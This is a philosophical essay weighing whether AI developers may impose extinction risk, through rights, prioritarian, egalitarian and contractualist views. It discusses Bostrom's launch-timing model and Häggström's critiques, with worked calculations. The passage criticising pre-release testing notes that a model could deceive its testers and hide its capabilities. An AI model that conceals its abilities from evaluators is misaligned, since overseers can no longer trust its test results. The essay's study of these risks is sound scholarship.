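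The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept from AI their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%. He argues that many other things could wipe humanity out and that AI might prevent this. Häggström doesn't give an exact figure, but says his limit is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the current risk. He also says developers should have to show that the risk is small before deployment.

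He also warns against applying the parameter to one release at a time. If OpenAI may take a 2% chance with GPT-5, it may presumably take another with GPT-6, and so may its rivals. After 35 independent releases the chance of extinction would be

1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 51%

To keep the total risk at 2%, each release would have to carry a risk of about 1 in 1,700. This calculation assumes that the risks are independent. If the danger depends mostly on one unknown fact, such as how hard it is to align AI, the risks overlap and the total grows more slowly. But later models are more capable and may be more dangerous. In either case, someone with a 2% limit should apply it to the total risk from the whole programme, which no single company controls.

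### Due care

Häggström asks developers to show that the risk is small, which is a kind of due care. Hansson gives the example of a person who throws a brick off a high building without checking whether anyone is below. The thrower should have looked, even if the brick lands on an empty pavement. If people have a right that others take reasonable care, only careless drivers violate it, so the right doesn't forbid driving.

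AI companies do look before they release a model. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tested for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomous action, and let the worst result set the overall risk level. Häggström describes three faults in this approach:

- No finite set of tests covers every situation the model will meet.
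- A model that can deceive its testers may hide what it can do. OpenAI's update of April 2025 listed this among the abilities it did not yet test for.
- The testers have to run the model before they know whether running it is safe.

These criticisms date from August 2025, and testing can improve. Relying on an imperfect test isn't necessarily careless, since doctors do it every day. But the care required depends on the hazard. A driver who can't check the brakes shouldn't drive. Similarly, if developers can't find out whether a system would kill everyone, they can't satisfy a duty of care by doing their best and then running it.

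### Whether a majority can consent for everyone

In medicine, a patient can stop an operation by refusing consent. Häggström doubts that this rule can govern large engineering projects. If every person on Earth had a veto, one refusal would block any project that affects everybody, and the technological progress that has created so much wealth would stop. Hansson has pointed out that anything less than a veto leaves some people unable to opt out, and he thinks it wrong to call that informed consent.

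Häggström concludes that the medical model doesn't fit and asks for collective democratic consent instead. He argues that even if nobody dies, the companies' plans are likely to upend the labour market and transform all of society, so going ahead without such consent looks like an injustice to everyone. He wants elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters understand it. Nozick recognised a related problem, that someone has to be entitled to decide which dangerous activities are valuable enough to allow. A society might reasonably allow trains because of their value and forbid forced Russian roulette, even where the two are equally dangerous. AI companies currently decide for themselves whether their work is valuable enough to justify the danger.

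A vote by Jeb's neighbours wouldn't have answered his complaint about the flights because, on Thomson's account of consent, people who consent to a harm give up only their own claim against it. Suppose 51 of a ferry's 100 passengers vote for a shortcut through rocks that saves five minutes and has a 1% chance of drowning everyone. The other 49 have much the same complaint as they would if the captain had decided alone. But if a storm has made every route dangerous, somebody has to choose one, and a vote is probably the fairest way.

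On Aaronson's argument, humanity is already in the storm, since people face disease, war and other threats whether or not anyone builds AI. A rights theorist can answer that a company doesn't impose those threats by declining to build. A cancer patient has a serious claim to help, but it is far from clear that the patient has a right to help that endangers everyone. On a rights view, then, building AI looks more like taking the shortcut, and a majority vote for it doesn't answer the minority's complaint.

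A majority that votes to wait is in a stronger position than one that votes to proceed, because nobody has a right to have a company gamble with other people's lives. Polls are therefore more useful to opponents of the AI race than to its supporters. In the US poll that accompanied the Future of Life Institute's campaign, very few respondents supported carrying on as now. Häggström cites press reports of polls from 2023 and 2025 as signs that a silent majority, at least in the West, wants to slow down.

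If these polls are right, developers don't have even the weaker, democratic kind of approval. But the polls don't show what level of risk the public would accept. A respondent who wants AI to be "safe" might have in mind a 1% chance of extinction or Russell's one in 100 million a year. And Americans make up only about 4% of the people at risk, so even if they came to approve, that wouldn't make it permissible to impose the risk on everyone else.

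### The human right to life

Governments may already have a legal duty to regulate AI. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that this duty follows from the human right to life, which Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects. The right forbids states to take life arbitrarily. It also obliges them to protect people from other threats, including those from private companies and non-human sources. The European Court of Human Rights has applied this duty to a natural disaster. A state can also be responsible for dangers that begin on its territory and harm people abroad.

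The legal right covers risk as well as harm. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, said in 2019 that states must respond to reasonably foreseeable threats to life, and that they can violate the right even if nobody dies. Druzin and colleagues add the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible damage. They infer that states must assess the risk from AI and set up rules for licensing, supervision and security. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) also holds that states must protect people from AI harms, and that human extinction by AI would likely qualify as a crime against humanity.

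The argument has serious legal limits, several of which Druzin and colleagues acknowledge:

- Human rights law binds states. A private developer has no direct duty under it.
- In some cases the European court has required a "real and immediate risk" to particular people, which would be hard to show for extinction.
- Lawyers disagree about whether the precautionary principle requires states to act or merely permits them to. The International Court of Justice has declined to treat it as shifting the burden of proof to whoever wants to go ahead.
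- The Human Rights Committee endorsed precaution for environmental threats, and Druzin and colleagues extend it to AI by analogy.

One of their precedents, *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, is also weaker than it looks. The committee considered a threat from rising seas that lay ten to fifteen years ahead, but it didn't find that Australia had violated the right to life. States also have discretion over how to protect people, so a court that accepted the whole argument might be satisfied with a modest licensing scheme. The argument adds to the moral case a duty on governments to reduce a risk they didn't create.

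### "The AI would do the killing"

Thomson's work on causation suggests that a developer would not escape responsibility merely because an AI made the decision to kill everyone, since two people can both cause the same harm. In Thomson's example, a man asks his neighbour on a blisteringly hot day, "Hot enough for you?" The neighbour flies into a rage and shoots the mailman in the foot. Thomson thinks the man who made the remark caused the injury, even though the causal chain passes through the neighbour's voluntary act.

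The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré held a different view of causation, as Thomson acknowledges. But the developer's position is weak even on a stricter view. The man who remarked on the heat isn't to blame, because he couldn't have foreseen the shooting, whereas AI developers have discussed the danger in public for years. A landlord wrongs her tenants as soon as she gives the keys of their building to someone she thinks has a one-in-ten chance of murdering them, even though she wouldn't commit the murders herself.

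Developers could add that nobody can predict what such a complex system will do. Druzin and colleagues think that someone who knows the effects are unpredictable and possibly grave, and goes ahead anyway, should bear more responsibility for what follows.

### Developers who believe they lower the risk

Some developers think superintelligence is coming anyway and everyone will be safer if a careful company builds it first. Häggström sees this belief in the history of the industry. DeepMind set out to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and distrust of OpenAI later led to Anthropic and xAI. He replies that this belief explains the developers' behaviour but doesn't excuse it.

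That does not clearly follow if the belief is true. Suppose a gunman is about to fire at a sleeping man with two bullets in six chambers. I can't stop him, but I can persuade him to let me fire instead, with only one bullet in the gun. The sleeper's chance of death falls from one in three to one in six. If there is no time to wake him, he would surely want me to do it, and it is hard to see what complaint he would have.

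The defence works only if my shot replaces the gunman's. If he fires as well, the sleeper's chance of death rises to

1 − (4/6 × 5/6) ≈ 44%

So a careful lab has to show that its system would replace a more dangerous one. The industry's history gives reason to doubt this, since the new companies joined their rivals without replacing them. A later entrant could still reduce the danger in other ways, such as by developing safety methods that its rivals adopt, but it might also make them hurry. Each founder could be right that one more careful company helps, given that the others exist, even though the companies together leave everyone in greater danger than if none of them had started.

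On Thomson's view, a developer who wrongly but reasonably believes that building AI makes people safer still infringes their claims if it kills them, though she may not be to blame. If an engineer thinks there is a 25% chance that the strategy is a terrible mistake, the other 75% doesn't make it permissible. Unlike the sleeper, the public can be asked for consent, and companies that say they are reducing everyone's risk have time to ask. They could also press for a halt that binds their rivals, which would be better for the public than building AI with a lower risk of killing people.

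### One victim or eight billion

Rights views can therefore condemn AI developers under certain conditions. The risk must be large, or extinction must be a normal result of what they are building. The people at risk must have neither agreed to it nor received a fair return, and the developers must not be replacing something worse. None of these conditions depends on the number of victims, so gambling with even one stranger's life can infringe her rights.

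A rights theorist could say that eight billion infringements are worse than one, as McCarthy does when he prefers the pond to the river. But that means adding different people's complaints together, which the convergence claim was supposed to avoid. Nozick holds that one may not infringe a right even to reduce the total number of infringements, though he leaves room for an exception to avert "catastrophic moral horror". The number of victims might then matter to a government deciding whether to seize a lab's property to prevent extinction, but it wouldn't make the lab's original gamble any more forbidden.

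## Priority for the worst off

A prioritarian can easily explain why eight billion deaths are worse than one, because the view adds up everyone's losses, giving extra weight to the losses of the worst off. Bostrom argues that concern for the worst off is a reason to build superintelligence sooner, although prioritarians might be expected to oppose any risk of extinction, which would take everything from people who have very little.

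### The formula

The prioritarian formula adds up g(w) for everyone, where w is a person's well-being over a whole life. In *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy*, Adler describes g as strictly increasing and strictly concave.

"Strictly increasing" means that extra well-being always adds to the total, however well off the person is. "Strictly concave" means that each further unit adds less than the one before. If g is the square root, raising one person from 16 to 25 adds 1 to the total, and so does raising another from 81 to 100, so nine units for the worse-off person count as much as nineteen for the better-off one.

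When the outcome is uncertain, prioritarians have to choose whether to apply g before or after averaging over the possible outcomes. *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction* (Adler, Hammitt and Treich 2012) compares the two methods. The ex post method applies g to each person's well-being in each outcome, then averages the results over the outcomes. The ex ante method averages each person's well-being over the outcomes, then applies g to that expected well-being.

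Suppose a gamble gives someone an even chance of 0 or 100, and the alternative is a certain 36. Ex ante, the gamble is worth √50, or about 7.1, which is more than the alternative's √36, or 6. Ex post, the gamble is worth half of √100, or 5, which is less than the alternative's 6. The ex post method is more cautious because it gives extra weight to the life that goes badly.

### Whom extinction harms most

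Extinction would kill the worst off, but the formula also depends on how much each person loses. Suppose a woman in deep poverty has had 10 units of well-being so far and would reach 20 by the end of her life, while a rich man has had 60 and would reach 90. If both die today, she loses 10 units and he loses 30. When we take the square root of each person's lifetime well-being, her loss comes to 1.31 and his to 1.74. Each unit she loses counts, on average, more than twice as much as each of his, but he loses three times as many, so his death makes the larger difference.

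A function that gives more priority to the badly off reverses this. If g(w) is −1/w, her loss counts nine times as much as his. So although extinction kills the worst off, whether their deaths account for most of its badness for a prioritarian depends on how much priority the function gives them.

A better argument concerns children. A baby who dies at six months has had less of almost everything than nearly any adult, however poor. Extinction would kill the people who are now worst off, and it would also leave hundreds of millions of children with some of the shortest lives anyone could have. This gives a prioritarian a very strong reason to prevent it, but a prioritarian also has to count the possibility that AI might lengthen and improve the worst lives.

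### Surgery for a fatal condition

In his earlier work on existential risk, Bostrom stressed the value of the far future. In his 2026 paper he adopts a person-affecting perspective, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because a player who puts down the gun is safe, but people will still die if no one builds superintelligence. Disease, ageing and other causes kill about 170,000 people a day.

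He compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease. Without a bypass operation, the patient can expect a few more months, with a daily risk of death that slowly rises. The patient might die during the operation, but if it works, it brings many more years in better health.

His simplest model asks whether launching superintelligence now would raise average life expectancy compared with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, since global life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could cure ageing and keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live another 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400, years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

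(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The threshold depends on how much people stand to gain. If success gave people 60 more years instead of 40, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. In a LessWrong discussion of his paper, Bostrom said he had picked 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high.

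### Why the worst off might want an earlier launch

Waiting could make AI safer, but some people would die during the wait. If the risk of catastrophe, p, falls by a fixed proportion each year, Bostrom's model gives a best delay of

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here r is the rate at which the risk falls, m₀ is a person's yearly risk of death before the launch, and m₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch. If the answer is zero or negative, the best time to launch is now.

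Bostrom puts the average person's risk of death into this formula, but the best launch date can differ widely between individuals. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50% and falls each year by a tenth of its current level. Someone who can expect to live only five more years does best with an immediate launch, while someone who can expect another sixty does best with a wait of almost thirteen years, until the risk has fallen to about 13%.

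Bostrom's prioritarian argument builds on this disagreement. The old and the sick may die before a safer launch, while people whose lives are poor or miserable have less to lose and more to gain. If their interests get extra weight, the best launch date is earlier than it would be for a utilitarian who counted everyone now alive equally.

Bostrom argues that the rich have more years left to live than the poor, so he rejects the objection that the poor can wait longer because poor countries have younger populations. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries, and the younger populations of poor countries only partly offset this gap.

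### Four ways of counting a lifespan

The argument also depends on whether being old makes someone badly off. Bostrom considers four ways of counting a person's years:

- *Remaining years.* A person with five years left is worse off than one with sixty, so priority goes to the old. This favours an earlier launch.
- *Years already lived.* The young have had less life, so priority goes to them. This favours a later launch.
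- *Total years.* Priority goes to people whose whole lives will be shortest. In rich countries, if medicine keeps improving, these are mostly people around 80, because the young will benefit from decades of progress and centenarians have already outlived almost everyone. This favours an earlier launch. In poor countries many infants die, and Bostrom leaves the result open.
- *The "full cup".* It is bad to die before about 70, but living much longer than that adds little. The old already have their full share and the young might lose theirs. This favours a much later launch.

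Bostrom thinks it is a mistake to count only years already lived. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 from a genetic condition, and a single dose of a treatment that would let one of them reach 50. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have the stronger claim to it, despite having lived half as long.

He also rejects the full cup. He thinks extra years after 70 can look unappealing because old age now often brings illness, loneliness and pain. If AI restored people's health and kept their friends alive, an eighty-first year could be as good as a twenty-first. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

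The study is good evidence that old people value their remaining years. But prioritarians also care about how much a person has already had. An 80-year-old may want another year as much as a 20-year-old does and still have a weaker claim to it, having already lived 60 years longer.

In *Fair Innings?*, Adler, Ferranna and colleagues (2021) applied prioritarian formulas to US survival and income data. With a moderately concave g, reducing the risk of death mattered more for the young than for the old, and income made no difference. They say this matches how most people think about lifesaving policies. Their study concerned ordinary risks, with no prospect of living for centuries, but the results make it harder to assume that priority for the worst off means priority for the old.

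### A 75-year-old and a 20-year-old

A two-person example helps separate these effects. One person is 75 and the other is 20, and without AI both will die at 80. If AI succeeds, each lives another 1,400 years. If it fails, both die today. For simplicity, well-being here is the number of years a person lives.

The 20-year-old's whole life will last 80 years without AI, 1,420 if AI succeeds and 20 if it fails. With the square root as g, the risk p at which launching is exactly as good for her as never launching satisfies

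p√20 + (1 − p)√1,420 = √80

which gives about 87%. The same calculation for the 75-year-old, with lives of 80, 1,475 and 75 years, gives about 99%. The table compares these break-even risks with those under other functions. The last column adds the two people's values together.

| Value of a life of w years | Aged 75 | Aged 20 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| w (no priority) | 99.6% | 95.7% | 97.7% |
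| √w | 99.0% | 86.5% | 92.4% |
| −1/w (stronger priority) | 93.4% | 23.9% | 38.1% |
| w, capped at 70 years | Indifferent | 0% | 0% |

Under the cap, the 75-year-old has already had a full life, so neither success nor failure makes any difference to her. The 20-year-old would reach 70 without AI, so she can gain nothing that counts from it and might lose fifty years. She therefore refuses any risk. A less strict version of the full cup would also count improvements in quality of life, which Bostrom thinks would still matter, and the 20-year-old might then accept some risk.

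In the first three rows, the older person accepts more risk than the younger one, as Bostrom expects. However, giving more priority to the worst off makes both more cautious. The worst life in the example belongs to the 20-year-old killed by AI, so the more weight the formula gives to bad lives, the more that outcome counts against taking the risk. As the priority becomes extreme, the risk the younger person accepts falls towards zero.

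Bostrom reaches the opposite conclusion because he weights people by how well off they would be without AI. If the 75-year-old's interests count double because she has so few years left, the joint break-even risk rises from 97.7% to 98.3%. He gives no formula for this argument, and it doesn't hold on the ex post method. On the ex ante method, priority makes very little difference here. Using the square root of each person's expected lifespan gives a joint figure of 97.5%.

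I would not treat weights fixed by a world without AI as decisive.

 If AI kills a healthy 20-year-old, she has had a very short life, and the good prospects she once had don't change that.

Still, some of the worst off would gain a great deal. With the square root, a 20-year-old with an illness that will kill her at 21 has a break-even risk of about 99.7%, because she has only a year to lose. The overall verdict depends on how many people are in her position and how many are young and healthy. With a median age of just over 30, the world has far more healthy young people than dying ones.

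### What the patient wants

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom's model leaves out most of what people want. He expects that an ordinary person would be baffled if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, and certainly would not answer 95% or 20%. People also care about what happens after their deaths. Overriding these preferences for people's own good would be paternalistic, and he thinks developers need the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

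Häggström is guessing at the answer, and someone with a year to live might well give a different one. His point about preferences still matters to a prioritarian. If well-being consists partly in getting what one wants, the model greatly overstates how much someone with no wish to live for centuries gains from a successful launch. Consent is harder to include because the formula ranks outcomes only by how well people's lives go.

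In the LessWrong discussion, Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery, and that an analysis of the odds can help the patient decide. That is true of a real patient, who risks only their own life. But the 75-year-old can't have this operation without the 20-year-old having it too.

Old people may also have other ways to live longer. Bostrom accepts that an anti-ageing breakthrough without superintelligence could make a much longer wait worthwhile. A commenter complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is over the next few decades. The criticism is fair, because the more likely the breakthrough is, the weaker the case for rushing to superintelligence for the sake of the old.

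Bostrom doesn't recommend launching at a 97% risk. He says that his models don't by themselves support any policy, and he considers only people alive now. His tentative advice is to move quickly until the technology exists, then be ready to pause briefly before full deployment, when researchers can study the actual system. He also lists many ways a badly designed pause could backfire, for example by moving the work to less careful developers. Häggström calls the restriction to living people a "deniability clause" and worries that policymakers will take Bostrom's conclusions literally.

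### If only some people get the longer life

Bostrom's figures assume that everyone who survives gets the extra years. Another commenter doubted this because rich people or powerful countries might keep the treatments for themselves, and asked whether the gamble would still be worth taking if only 3,000 billionaires benefited.

The go/no-go model can answer that. If a fraction f of the population gets 1,400 years and everyone else still gets 40, the break-even risk is

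1 − 40 / (40 + 1,360f)

If one person in ten benefits, the break-even risk falls from 97% to about 77%. If one in a hundred benefits, it is about 25%. If only 3,000 of eight billion people benefit, average life expectancy rises by less than five hours, and the break-even risk is about 1 in 78,000.

These figures still include no extra weight for the worst off. People who never receive the treatment face the full risk of death and gain nothing, so their break-even risk is zero. If they are also the poorest, a prioritarian gives their losses the most weight, and Bostrom's argument becomes a case against launching. His argument therefore depends on a prediction about who will get the benefits, and he says most questions about their distribution are outside the scope of his paper.

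Some commenters feared that whoever controlled a superintelligence might use it to dominate everyone else, perhaps for a very long time, which would be worse than exclusion. Prioritarians have particular reason to worry about this. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, explains that on the standard formula, a life below the level worth living is more bad than a life equally far above that level is good. Even a modest chance of creating many lives not worth living could therefore outweigh a good chance of great benefits.

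However, treatments often become cheaper, and an AI that made medicine very cheap could help the poor most. A developer who appeals to the interests of the worst off should be able to explain how the treatments would reach them.

### Killing 97% to save 3%

Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of extinction in his model can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. This invites an objection. Suppose a launch would certainly kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and give the other 3% another 1,400 years each. Average life expectancy would be 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years, which is more than 40. In the model, this launch is therefore exactly as good as one with a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of giving everyone another 1,400 years.

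Most people would find the certain massacre monstrous. The gamble gives each person the same 3% chance of survival and will probably leave no survivors, so it is hard to see why it should be more acceptable.

A defender of the model can say that it only compares life expectancies, and that killing people is different from allowing a risky technology. That difference helps a government that declines to ban AI more than it helps a company that builds it. The objection also doesn't show that every launch is wrong. At a 1% risk, the equivalent massacre would kill 80 million people and give everyone else over a thousand years of healthy life. That still seems monstrous, but perhaps because the killing would violate the victims' rights, which the prioritarian formula leaves out.

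The prioritarian formula also fails to distinguish the massacre from the gamble if the people involved are alike. Ex post, each person has a 97% chance of a short life and a 3% chance of a very long one in both cases, and the formula adds these up one person at a time. An egalitarian does see a difference, because the massacre leaves survivors who are vastly better off than the dead, while the gamble gives everyone the same fate.

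### Equality when everyone dies

Telic egalitarians, who care about outcomes, think it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others through no choice or fault of their own. Extinction might seem to eliminate this inequality completely, because once everyone is dead, nobody is worse off than anybody else.

This is much less plausible if equality concerns whole lives. In the two-person example, both people live to 80 without AI. If AI kills them today, one has lived 75 years and the other 20. If AI succeeds, they live 1,475 and 1,420 years, so launching creates a 55-year gap either way.

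The gap matters less when both lives are very long. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, adds up the differences between every pair of people and divides by the square of the population and by the average:

G = (sum of |wᵢ − wⱼ| over all pairs) / (N² × average w)

For these two people, the measure of inequality is 0 without AI, about 0.29 if AI kills them and about 0.01 if AI succeeds. On this measure, extinction is the least equal outcome because the young die at a much earlier age than the old.

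An egalitarian argument for having no more children is harder to answer. Its premises are that inequality is bad and that, as long as people are born, some will be worse off than others. Mogensen examines the conclusion that it would be best for equality if nobody else came into existence. It doesn't follow that this would be best overall, since egalitarians can also value happiness, but he still finds the conclusion shocking.

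The argument needs two assumptions. The first is that the badness of inequality adds up, so more unequal pairs always make things worse. Mogensen tests this with an example from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. In one population, one person has a well-being of 10 and another has 20. In a second, one person has 10 and 999 people have 20. The differences between pairs add up to 10 in the first population and 9,990 in the second, so the second is far worse on this assumption. The Gini coefficient gives the opposite ranking, with about 0.17 for the first population and 0.0005 for the second.

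The second assumption is that inequality is bad but equality isn't good in itself. Arrhenius also describes a positive egalitarianism, which values each pair of equally well-off people. The larger population has 999 unequal pairs but 498,501 equal ones, so a positive egalitarian could prefer it. Mogensen nonetheless thinks both assumptions are credible if telic egalitarianism is credible.

He suggests that justice may work in the same way. If the aim is to minimise injustice, the best way to achieve it is for no new people to be born. A concern for equality or justice may therefore not count automatically against extinction. But the argument favours an end to births, which doesn't require anyone to die. A generation that freely chose to have no children would achieve the aim as well as a catastrophe would, without cutting short the lives of the young. The argument therefore gives an egalitarian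 no reason to let a developer endanger people who are already alive.

### Sharing out the risk

Egalitarians may also care about how risks are shared, and want to avoid loading them onto a few people. In 1980 Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* that this wish has a surprising consequence. Suppose one person faces a 20% risk of death and another faces none. A policy could give each of them an independent 10% risk instead. The expected number of deaths stays at 0.2, but the possible outcomes change:

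| | Nobody dies | One person dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person bears the whole risk | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Two people share it | 81% | 18% | 1% |

Sharing the risk makes it slightly more likely that nobody dies, but also makes it possible for both to die. So when the expected number of deaths is the same, anyone who judges policies only by the number of deaths and prefers equal risks must prefer a small chance of many deaths to a larger chance of few. Keeney defined catastrophe aversion as the opposite preference and showed that it conflicts with a preference for equal risks.

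In a follow-up, *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, people chose between the certain death of one unidentified person in a population of N and an independent 1/N risk of death for each person. If N is a million, the independent risks have about a 37% chance of killing nobody and a 26% chance of killing more than one person. The results suggested that most people are averse to catastrophes.

Keeney's result doesn't imply that egalitarians should welcome extinction risk. It compares policies that are alike in other ways, such as their benefits, and assumes that only the number of deaths matters and that the risks are independent. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) shows that when risks aren't independent, equalising them can make a catastrophe either more or less likely. In its example, two people face independent risks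 of 50% and 25%, so the chance that both die is 12.5%. A policy then gives each of them a 37.5% risk. The chance that both die falls to zero if they never die in the same circumstances, and rises to 37.5% if they always die together.

Extinction risk from AI is already equal in this sense, and either everyone dies or no one does. If each of eight billion people faced an independent 10% risk of death, almost exactly 800 million would die. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, each person's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same, but if the catastrophe happens, ten times as many people die. A concern for equal risks gives no reason to prefer one case over the other.

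An egalitarian who looks at the outcomes may even prefer the extinction risk. Adler and colleagues describe a method, studied by the economist Marc Fleurbaey, that finds the level of well-being that would be as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. Suppose a dead person has a well-being of 0 and a survivor has 100. If one of two people is certain to die, the average square root of their well-being is 5, which is equivalent to both having 25. If they face an even chance of both living or both dying, the level is either 100 or 0, so the expected level is 50. By this method, it is better for them to share the same fate, although the expected number of deaths is one in both cases.

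Ordinary prioritarianism ranks these two options equally, whether applied ex ante or ex post. Adler and colleagues explain that it evaluates each person separately, so whether someone dies alone or along with everyone else makes no difference. On this view, a 10% chance of extinction is exactly as bad for people now alive as the certain death of a randomly chosen tenth of them.

A prioritarian who thinks extinction is worse can put the whole weighted sum through a second concave function. Adler and colleagues show that this makes the ex post method averse to catastrophes, so that each death matters more when many other people die too. But the second function applies to everyone's well-being added together, so it doesn't support a convergence claim that is supposed not to rely on aggregation.

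## Contractualism and what each person could object to

Contractualists do not use such totals. On the usual reading, Scanlon compares the principle that would permit an act with the alternatives. He looks for the person with the strongest complaint against each principle, and he rejects a principle if that complaint outweighs every complaint against some alternative.

Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, retells Scanlon's case of Jones, who has had an accident in a television transmitter room and is suffering extremely painful electric shocks. His colleagues can rescue him only by interrupting a World Cup match for about fifteen minutes, which would annoy millions of viewers. Scanlon thinks they must rescue him, however many people are watching. But he also thinks a company may build new transmission towers to improve reception, as long as it takes precautions, even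 though some of the workers will probably suffer injuries as bad as Jones's. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, suspects that the real difference is certainty, since everyone knows that Jones is in pain but nobody knows beforehand which workers will have accidents.

An AI developer is more like the tower company, since nobody is certain to die. Whether the developer may go ahead therefore depends on how strongly a person can object to being put at risk.

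### Frick's vaccines

The philosopher Johann Frick measures complaints ex ante. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, subtitled his article "How to count the numbers without aggregating", and his main example shows what he means. A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, lists three that doctors could produce:

- A crippling vaccine saves every child but leaves each with one permanently paralysed leg.
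- A chancy vaccine gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, independently of the others.
- A selective vaccine fully protects 999,000 children but does nothing for 1,000 others, whom doctors can identify in advance from their genes.

Frick prefers the chancy vaccine to the crippling one. Suppose that for Ann, one of the children, full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. The crippling vaccine is then worth 8 to her and the chancy one 0.999 × 10, or 9.99. Anyone who cared only about Ann would give her the chancy vaccine, and the same is true of every other child. About a thousand of them will die, but the doctors can tell each family that they chose what was best for that child given what they knew at the time.

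They couldn't say this to the families of the 1,000 children whom the selective vaccine would fail. Those children could object that they were certain to die, so Frick would rather use the crippling vaccine than the selective one. The chancy and selective vaccines lead to about the same number of deaths, but Frick distinguishes them because with the chancy vaccine "we know that someone will die", while with the selective one "there is someone whom we know will die".

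### Whoever turns out to lose

In his 1998 book, Scanlon took the ex post side, considering risky activities from the standpoint of someone who ends up seriously injured. By that standard, using the chancy vaccine is wrong, because some child will almost certainly die from it, and death is worse than a paralysed leg. Elizabeth Ashford, whom Fried cites, thinks Scanlon can't give up this standpoint without abandoning his theory's central commitment, which is to judge principles by their actual effects on particular people.

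One of Michael Otsuka's cases makes the ex post view attractive. A comet is bringing a deadly pathogen to the United States. The government can stop it either in a way that causes Bob Johnson to lose a leg, or in a way that puts 40 million Californians under a roulette wheel whose ball will kill exactly one of them at random. Each Californian faces a one in 40 million risk of death, which is no worse than many everyday risks, so ex ante no Californian has a complaint nearly as strong as Bob's. Otsuka still thinks the government should let Bob lose the leg, because someone in California would otherwise lose their life, and it seems wrong to ignore that person just because nobody can name them yet.

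The problem with the ex post view is that almost any activity can give someone a complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who benefits from cars all his life until a blameless driver kills him. He would have been better off in a city without cars, and no inconvenience to other people is as bad as his early death. If his complaint is decisive, nobody may drive. John Broome called this result "moral gridlock". Scanlon has since moved away from the ex post view, and Rüger says Scanlon credits an early version of Frick's article for the change.

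Rüger thinks he should have stayed and amended it. In his main case against Frick, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. One box is made of ordinary glass, and if the villain shoots at it, the person inside will die. The other 25 are made of heavy glass, and if he shoots at those instead, the splinters will disfigure the people inside, leaving each with a well-being of 9.5 out of 10. You have to choose. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, every contractualist tells you to save her. Now suppose the boxes are opaque. Each hostage has a 1-in-26 chance of being in the ordinary box, so each can expect

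(25/26) × 10 ≈ 9.62

if the villain shoots at that box, and about 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Frick's theory now tells you to let the person in the ordinary box die. Rüger can't see why opaque glass should matter so much, and he has a point, since the person in the box is just as real whether or not you can see her.

Steuwer repairs the ex ante view to handle this case. Suppose the Californian who would die is the one with a certain genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who that is, but the description already fits one particular person, and Steuwer holds that this person can object as someone who faces certain death. The hostage in the ordinary box could object in the same way. Under the roulette wheel, no victim has been determined yet, so Steuwer thinks nobody has such a complaint and the government may use the wheel.

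Fried doubts that any version works. In her view, the ex post standpoint "proves too much", because it rules out nearly every act, and the ex ante standpoint "proves too little". When everyone faces similar odds, the principle that is best for each person is roughly the one with the highest total welfare. Frick's vaccines are an example, since a utilitarian would also choose the risky one.

When people's prospects differ, however, Frick can disagree sharply with the utilitarian. In one case, a miner is trapped, and the money for his rescue could instead cut 100 colleagues' risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. Cutting the risk would save two lives in expectation, but Frick rescues the miner, because his complaint against certain death is stronger than any one colleague's complaint against an extra 2 percentage points of risk. With 1,000 colleagues, cutting the risk would save twenty lives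 in expectation, and Frick concedes that his theory goes too far. He would let a concern for the greater loss of life override it, which is sensible but brings back aggregation.

### A one-in-ten chance of killing everyone

Suppose a developer's system has a 10% chance of killing everyone today and a 90% chance of giving people five extra years of life. Someone who would otherwise live another r years can expect a change of

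0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × r

years if she shares in the benefits, and a loss of 0.1 × r if she doesn't.

| Person | Years left without AI | Expected change with a share of the benefits | Expected change without a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dying patient | 1 | +4.4 | −0.1 |
| 75-year-old | 5 | +4.0 | −0.5 |
| Average person | 40 | +0.5 | −4.0 |
| 20-year-old | 60 | −1.5 | −6.0 |
| Newborn | 80 | −3.5 | −8.0 |

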